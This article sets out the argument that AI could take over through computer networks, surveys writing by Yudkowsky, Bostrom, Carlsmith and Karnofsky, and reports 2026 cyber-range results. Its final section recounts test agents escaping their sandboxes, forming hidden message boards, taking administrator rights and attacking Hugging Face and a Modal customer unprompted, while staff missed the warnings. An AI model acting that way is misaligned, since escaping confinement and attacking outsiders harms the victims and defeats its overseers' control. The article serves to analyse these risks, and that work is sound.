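# AI takeover through computer systems, and the case for reliable goal alignment

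## The argument in steps, and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over humanity that people cannot reverse. Writers have imagined several routes to it, including persuasion, wealth, new weapons and the computer networks on which modern societies depend. The case for worrying about the network route has two parts. The first is that a sufficiently capable AI, running on the world's networked computers, could gain control over humanity if it chose. The second is that, given this ability, the central problem is to make sure that the AI does not want to.

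"Sufficiently capable" usually means at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some authors assume a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. An AI agent is an AI model that uses a computer to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. Agents are already widely used, and a model can be one without being an AGI or a superintelligence.

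The claim about priorities calls for goal alignment. An AI has this property when its aims do not lead it to act against the people it should serve, even when it could. An AI that behaves well only because it lacks the chance to do otherwise is therefore not aligned. Alignment is reliable when it holds across all copies of a model, all situations and all opportunities, not only in typical use.

### The five steps

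Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A capable AI could get into many computer systems.
2. It could remain there against a human response.
3. Control of computers could become control of society.
4. Such an AI might want this.
5. So reliable goal alignment is the central problem.

Step 1 is about how well AI models can break into computer systems. Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or its set-up that let someone act without authorisation. Researchers measure how well models find and exploit these flaws on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attackers or defenders. They often first switch off some of a model's safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from doing harm.

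Step 2 is about the AI's ability to persist. A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Self-replication is when an AI sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Step 2 claims more than either of these, since it requires that people look for the intruder, try to remove it, and fail.

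Step 3 extends the argument from machines to people, who can disobey a computer, disconnect it or do without it. Steps 1 to 3 make up the claim about ability, and any one of them could be false even if the other two were true. An AI might break into thousands of networks but lose access to them all within a week, or it might keep access for years but gain no more from it than a successful criminal gang does.

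Step 4 concerns an AI's motive for seeking power. The usual argument is that power is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps to get something else, as money does. Writers also point to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

Step 5 is a judgement about where to put effort, and it does not follow from steps 1 to 4 alone. People can also make an AI safe by restricting what it can do; the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided safety methods into those that control an AI's capability and those that shape its motives. Someone may therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and still think that better-defended computers are the right response. Step 5 also requires the premise that restrictions will not hold against an AI that can do what steps 1 to 3 describe.

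### What "could if it chose" claims

The claim about ability is conditional, since it concerns what an AI could do if it tried. A locksmith could open most of the front doors in a town, so the character of locksmiths matters, but their skill alone is no reason to expect burglaries. Similarly, evidence that an AI can break into networks is relevant to step 1 but not to step 4.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argues that any superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals fits this definition unless it is aligned well enough to guarantee that it avoids harm to humanity. He grants that the harm is not certain, but replies that nobody has yet worked out how to build a sufficiently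 aligned AI, and that the gap in power between such a system and humans could magnify even a slight misalignment. His argument rests on the lack of a guarantee, which is a weaker premise than a prediction of hostility and easier to defend, though it leaves open how likely the harm is.

Words such as "chose" and "want" also need care, because they suggest human craving. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes the blog Cold Takes, prefers "aim", which he illustrates with the chess computer Deep Blue in his 2022 essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* Deep Blue calculates where each possible move might lead and favours moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. It need not desire checkmate as a person desires food. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser, limited access to a bank account and the instruction to buy a great television for a great price. Its available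 "moves" include writing to strangers and running code, so its plan could include deceiving a seller or exploiting a security flaw without any malice. He does not say that an assistant would do this, and he expects companies to correct such behaviour where they can detect it. On his account, the danger requires AI systems that are powerful enough to defeat humans and have aims that humans did not intend.

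### Why computers, and whose permission

Banks, hospitals, power grids, ports and telephone companies all run on software, and most of that software exchanges data with other machines. These connections save money by letting an engineer adjust a pumping station from an office fifty miles away, or a shop reorder stock automatically. But an intruder can use the same connections, and the effects can reach beyond the computers themselves. In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no connection to the internet. In 2016 a Russian hack caused blackouts in Ukraine.

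Unlike a human burglar, an AI is software, so it can run on a computer it reaches as well as use it as a tool. One reason Bengio expects AI to overtake people is that an AI system on one computer could copy itself to any number of others it can access, and then pool what all the copies learn.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) writes that anything on the internet is in principle open to unauthorised access, through technical means, trickery or both, and that attackers sometimes reach even machines kept off it. He puts the damage at trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but calls it largely manageable. Defenders look for vulnerabilities at least as fast as attackers do, and repair them. Break-ins are common enough to make step 1 plausible, but societies have lived with them for decades without losing control of anything essential, which is some evidence that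 steps 2 and 3 are harder.

An AI can also get inside a computer system without breaking in, because people can give it access. A company that wants an agent to answer customers, repair software or pay invoices has to give it passwords and permissions, and an agent that has them doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability to get in. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use the language of personnel security and treat the AI as a trusted insider that might cause harm to achieve its goals. Their title comes from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills members of a spaceship's crew. HAL didn't need to hack the ship, because the crew relied on it to open the doors. Repairing flaws helps keep intruders out, but defending against an insider requires deciding how much to trust it with and then watching what it does. Giving AI systems access also affects step 3, because the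 more of an economy's work people hand to them, the less would remain to seize.

Sourbut sorts rogue activity into four types, and his list draws the line between what has occurred and what has not:

- Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system. It has happened.
- Breaking out is leaving the confines that an AI's operators set for it. It has happened too.
- Full escape, in which an AI gets away from its operators altogether, remains hypothetical, though in Sourbut's view perhaps not far off.
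- Insider infiltration, the threat from within, is likewise hypothetical and perhaps nearby.

Sourbut's running example of the types that have happened is the attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the attack happened during pre-deployment testing. Breaking in and breaking out both belong to step 1. Full escape would only begin step 2, since an AI at large still has to survive the search for it. Sourbut leaves aside why AI systems go rogue, and some specialists object to the word "rogue". Oli Buckley, the cyber security professor interviewed in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, rejects it for this incident.

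### The early texts

The claim about ability predates AI agents, and its best-known proponents gave hacking a smaller role than readers of recent headlines might expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote one of the first extended treatments, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He bases his case for the power of AI on intelligence in general. In the 2006 draft of the chapter, he argues that people think of intelligence as book-learning and so suppose it is no match for a gun or for money, even though guns and money both depend on intelligence. Humans began with poor claws and teeth, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day build tanks. By "intelligence" he means whatever produced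 the tanks, including persuasion and long-term strategy. His reasoning doesn't involve hacking and would apply equally to a world without an internet.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky gives an early warning against inferring motive from ability, a mistake he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. The name comes from the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. That conclusion follows only if the superintelligence would want to bake them. His first example of the fallacy is the argument that people should not build AI because a powerful enough AI could overwhelm all human resistance. He says this argument fails without support for its unstated premise that the AI would decide to do so. The hopeful argument that AI will cure diseases because it could fails in the same way. Yudkowsky adds a qualification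 that later writers often drop, which is that treating capability and motive as separable parts of a mind is a useful human distinction but may not fit every AI.

This leads him to something close to step 5. He thinks it is hopeless to predict what "AIs" in general will do, because the range of possible minds is so wide. He sees the task as building one particular powerful system that its builders can justifiably say will have good effects. In his view, people can survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI if they know that they don't know. The path to catastrophe he describes starts with builders who wrongly believe they have succeeded.

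According to Karnofsky's summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats hacking as one of six "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond the human level. The book imagines an AI with all six, which can improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people, generate wealth, out-plan its opponents and develop advanced weapons.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the worry into an argument with premises that a reader can dispute one at a time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, claims that by 2070:

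1. it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve;
2. there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them;
3. it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy;
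4. some deployed systems will seek power with large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage;
5. this will grow to the point of permanently disempowering more or less all of humanity;
6. that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of six probabilities and can be small even when every premise looks likely. Carlsmith put it at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent in May 2022, and called the original figure "highly-unstable" and subjective. His premises 3 and 4 cover step 4. Steps 1 to 3 fall within his premise 5, where he discusses hacking mainly as something that would make other ways of gaining power easier. His examples of tasks that confer power are scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.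 He also warns that getting and keeping power takes much more than seeking it. His particular worry about AI, compared with other dangerous technology, is that a power-seeking agent would work against the people containing it, whereas nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

Karnofsky argues that the conclusion does not depend on superintelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, also from 2022, he assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could win. He supposes that training the first such system takes 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing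 power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The figures come from a simplified reading of a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and Karnofsky offers them as an illustration. He asks the reader to imagine a similar number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection.

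The importance of hacking in his essay depends on how many AI systems people have already built. If people use AI throughout the economy, they have mostly decided how many systems there are and where they work. The systems then already have most of the access they need, and hacking is one aid among several. If people have been cautious and run only a few systems, he thinks the concern should be any AI that can find enough security holes to gain its freedom, because otherwise it stays small. Much of the argument then depends on step 1.

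Together, these texts make a broader claim than the one about computer networks. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had other routes to takeover in mind, so showing that AI systems are poor hackers would not have refuted them. Finding that an AI model is an excellent hacker confirms one of the several abilities on which their conclusions rest.

### The chess analogy

In an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky sketches how AI systems might avoid shutdown and gather the resources to win. He calls the sketch necessarily speculative and offers it as a set of examples, and his case does not rest on any one of them. Others use a chess analogy to defend leaving the AI's moves unspecified. On AISafety.info, an introductory website, the example is someone playing Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, who can reasonably expect to lose without being able to predict Carlsen's winning moves.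 Anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as he does. Yudkowsky's chapter gives a gentler example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He expects to arrive even though he cannot predict any of the turns.

According to AISafety.info, the reasoning works only where the space of possible strategies is large and complex enough for a better player to find surprising ones. The website considers the real world complex enough, and lists hacking among a superintelligence's options, along with getting rich, persuading people, copying itself, inventing new technology and doing things nobody has thought of. Its second comparison is with chimpanzees, which humans would defeat even in equal numbers. Carlsmith finds this sort of argument suggestive but far from airtight, pointing out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled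 what happens to them.

Critics reply that the analogy hides the steps in dispute. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the central thesis of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to be unproven. The review found three questions still open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". The philosopher Adam Bales quotes this remark in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, then sets the doubt aside. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow, a question that a word like "win" leaves out.

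The analogy shows that it is unfair to demand the exact moves, and that the lack of a detailed plan is poor evidence that no plan exists. This removes an objection, but confidence that Carlsen will win needs separate support, which chess provides in ways that the world may not. The two sides start with equal forces, and the rules settle what counts as winning. If Carlsen started without his queen and both rooks, a good club player would probably beat him, however deeply he thought. A new AI might start much further behind than that, since people own the hardware, the power stations and the armies, or it might start well ahead if people have already handed over the running of them. People also know Carlsen's strength from his games rather than deducing it from his intelligence. For step 1, tests that set AI models against computer networks have begun to build a comparable record. No such record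 exists for step 3, where control of computers has to become control of a society.

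## What tests show about breaking into computer networks

Step 1 is the claim that a capable AI could get into many computer systems. Much of the public evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI first questioned models in a chat window, then gave them capture-the-flag challenges, short exercises in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed them 73 per cent of the time.

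### What a cyber range measures

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time. Someone attacking a real company has to complete dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts days or weeks. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing this longer kind of attack. The testers give an AI agent a goal and a starting point, and record whether it reaches the goal, how far it gets if it fails, and how much time and money it spends. Nobody tells the agent what to try next, so the result depends on planning and recovering from dead ends as well as technical skill.

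Long chains of steps also help to explain why scores on ranges can jump suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it will finish the whole attack about 19 per cent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99 per cent, it will finish about 72 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures are only an illustration. But a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

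### The Last Ones

AISI's first range of this kind to attract wide notice was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI deliberately left a route through the network for models to find.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher one. The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on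 industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI could learn little from the attempt about its skill with industrial machinery.

By May both numbers had risen. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the later results as 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the change from three to six could be partly luck. The change from no finishes by any model to several is harder to attribute to chance.

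AISI concluded from the April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The test range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

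### Zero Energy

AISI next built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route, so a model has to find one that the designers left by accident. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

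The institute reported its first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). The table shows the results for the three OpenAI models the institute tested, with times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
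| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, figures that made the headlines. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it, not AI attackers with human ones.

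AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Its staff also saw both Astra models approach the network as a research problem, which they had not seen in the institute's earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is evidence against the view that AI models hack only by repeating attacks that people have already written down.

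GPT-5.6 Sol had been available only since July, so models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in a few months. AISI adds that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Zero Energy is clearly harder than The Last Ones, but the institute cannot say by how much.

### The conditions behind the Zero Energy result

The tests took place under conditions that AISI reports at length, and they affect the argument about takeover in different ways.

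The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) warns that the results do not show how the models perform in public use. In particular, they do not show whether a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to talk the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards for the riskier kinds of help, and it vets people who want a more permissive version.

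The missing safeguards matter less for step 1, which is about what an AI could do if it chose. Training a model to refuse mainly changes what it chooses, so testing without that training is the right way to measure ability. Filters and monitoring are different because they could obstruct a model whatever its aims, at least while it ran on computers its developer controlled.

A greater limitation is that no security team was defending the network. Zero Energy ran automated security software, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, a long time to go unnoticed by an active security team. Such a team might have spotted the intruder and shut it out, or the models might have worked more quietly if they had needed to. The test cannot show which would have happened, or whether a model could have kept its access afterwards or caused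 real damage.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about taking over a network from within than about breaking in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately. The mistake is less damaging to the argument about takeover than it first appears, because a company that uses an AI agent deliberately gives it a foothold.

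Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several further conditions from the technical report:

- Some of the protections built into Windows were off, because they worked poorly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.

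Most organisations now rely on cloud services, so the last of these makes Zero Energy atypical, though not clearly easier to break into. A larger and messier network gives an intruder more ways in, but it is also harder to navigate.

Lack of internet access also held the models back. AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could each have improved the results, and it considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

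Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave the true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. This matters little, since a 78 per cent success rate would be alarming too. The greater weakness is that all the runs took place on the same network, Zero Energy. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra reliably defeats that network, but AISI has only this one example from which to generalise to other hardened networks.

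### Real software and hardware

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on many different targets. Its FrontierCyber tests use current, off-the-shelf software and devices instead of a simulated company. Each challenge gives the model a security goal that the testers can check, with no planted flaw or set route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 per cent. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty.

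| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard. Both models failed completely at the top level. The labels reflect how difficult people expected the challenges to be, which seems to be a poor guide to how difficult they are for a model, at least below the top level. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

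During the tests the model found several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that a product's makers don't yet know about. One was in a widely used database system, another in a common browser and a third in an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so on an ordinary computer an attacker would have needed another flaw to take over the browser completely.

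Irregular also ran ten long scenarios that each require a complete attack. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. It scored 100 per cent on short exercises in attacking networks, but on exercises in evasion the two models were almost level, at 52 and 51 per cent. These results come from one company and a small set of exercises, but the evasion scores are relevant to step 2, where an intruder has to survive people looking for it.

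Irregular and AISI probably tested against different levels of protection, which would explain why GPT-6 Astra beat a "hardened" network in one set of tests and failed against "fully hardened" targets in the other. Zero Energy follows good practice as a careful company might, but some protections are off and nobody monitors it for attacks. Together, the results support step 1 for ordinary and fairly well-protected systems, but not yet for the best-protected ones, which presumably include many that an AI would most need for a takeover.

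### How fast the ability is growing

AISI has also tried to measure how quickly models are improving, using what it calls a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete on its own with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds in four out of five attempts at tasks that take an expert an hour.

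In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the appearance of reasoning models in late 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 2 hours and 50 minutes in a year at the earlier rate, and to nearly 6 hours at the newer one. METR, a non-profit that studies AI performance in software engineering, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months in that field.

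Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above even the faster trend. AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend. Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the test set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the tests could not fully measure their ability. Help Net Security reports that without the token limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable time horizon.

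The evidence therefore doesn't support a precise doubling time for late 2026. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and, according to Thesis9, sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. The Zero Energy results are consistent with this. However, time horizons are measured on tasks without a live opponent, and the institute warned that they don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

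### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's assessments of its own models have also risen. The company rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two risk levels, High and Critical. When a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to tighten security and guard against both misuse by customers and deceptive behavior by the model during heavy use inside the company (Fortune, 2026).

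Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit, without human help, zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In July 2026, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, AI safety experts told Fortune that the company might already have passed its own Critical threshold without saying so. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the forthcoming Astra. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated the model Critical. AISI says the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models.

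The models meet the second part of the Critical definition because, given only a goal, they worked out new methods and defeated a network that its builders had hardened. It is less clear that GPT-6 Astra meets the first part, since it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Whether a model meets the definition also depends heavily on what counts as "hardened", which has no agreed threshold. Neither part requires a model to stay hidden, keep its access, or succeed while defenders fight back. A Critical rating therefore strongly supports step 1 but provides almost no evidence about step 2.

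### Attacks by people using AI

Criminals and governments have been using AI models to attack real networks, which have defenders and were not set up as experiments. In these attacks, people choose the targets. Some agents have also gone beyond their tests without anyone directing them to, which raises different questions.

For much of 2026 the expected wave of attacks did not arrive. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. The journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that by late September software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, was still warning that attacks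 would rise.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two accounts are not fully consistent, perhaps because organisations take time to discover and report a break-in. The attackers were using software that directs an AI model through an attack. Developers had written much of this software so that companies could test their own defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

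Speed is the clearest difference from older attacks. In one intrusion at an internet provider, which Microsoft linked to an AI attack tool, the intruders compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Few organisations could gather the people to discuss an incident in that time, let alone respond. The NCSC says the tools search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally alter attackers' goals.

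Yet the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may not be. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) similarly argue that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks.

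The finding is good evidence against the idea that AI has made defence hopeless. It is weaker evidence about what a highly capable AI could do, because the attackers mostly relied on cheap models and ready-made tools rather than on systems that invent new methods, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed, so its evidence over-represents those that are easy to detect. The agency revisited its earlier advice when the Zero Energy results came out. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of the leading models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

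Preventable attacks can still succeed. Horne said the threat was growing because organisations had tolerated vulnerabilities for far too long and attackers could now find them on a scale that was once unimaginable. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An AI trying to break into many systems would not need to breach the well-run ones if enough others lacked basic security.

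### From one network to the world's systems

A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at a median cost of $168 each. Multiplying that number by a success rate of 100 per cent does not give even a rough estimate of how many companies the model could take over.

A model's success rate depends on the target's defences as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra's results range from 100 per cent on Zero Energy to zero on Irregular's Elite challenges. To estimate what share of the world's networks a model could enter, researchers would need to test it on a representative sample, with real staff, cloud services and forgotten old machines, which nobody has done.

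Attacks also affect one another, because a victim that notices an intruder can warn others, and security companies can then look for the same signs elsewhere. If each break-in has only a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of getting through 100 break-ins without one is about 37 per cent, and through 500 it is less than 1 per cent. An alarm may not stop an attacker, particularly one that moves through a network in minutes, but it puts later targets on guard, and the calculation assumed they were unsuspecting. Attacking thousands of networks at once would leave less time for warnings but would be far more conspicuous.

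Shared software can help either attackers or defenders. Thousands of organisations run the same database or operating system, so a single unknown flaw could expose them all, but a single repair can protect all those that install it. AI is also speeding up repairs. In the speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne noted that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a single month, he said.

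Shared flaws matter for the argument because they change the worst case without changing the average. If a thousand networks each have a 10 per cent chance of falling to a particular AI, and their weaknesses are unrelated, about a hundred will fall, and the chance that all of them do is effectively zero. If they all depend on one program, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw in it, either all thousand fall or none do. The average is a hundred in both cases, but only in the second could an AI get into every network at once. It would keep that advantage only until people found and repaired the flaw.

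## When AI agents attacked real systems in 2026

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test went on to attack people and organisations outside it, although nobody had told them to. The incidents provide evidence about step 1 that cyber ranges cannot, because the targets had real data and real defenders. They are also relevant to step 4, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and investigators could read it afterwards.

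### The test and the early warnings

The first incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models can hack. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size, which it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

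Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks.

The incident had begun in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some training tasks depended on files that the agents could not reach. On 12 May an agent asked for a missing file by leaving a note in a shared internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Other agents found the notes and added their own, so the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents were also exploiting the service to reach the internet.

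OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The people on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

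OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

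The rebuilt service kept the agents apart for less than a day. On 8 July they regained access to the internet and set up new message boards. The busiest board began with a request for help from an agent that had spent hours on its task and decided it was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

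OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most about 6 per cent of the total. Many of the others probably never came across the board, so their absence doesn't show that they chose not to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

On 9 July agents took control of a customer's test environment on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base. The next day an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and it shared them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine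 to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers).

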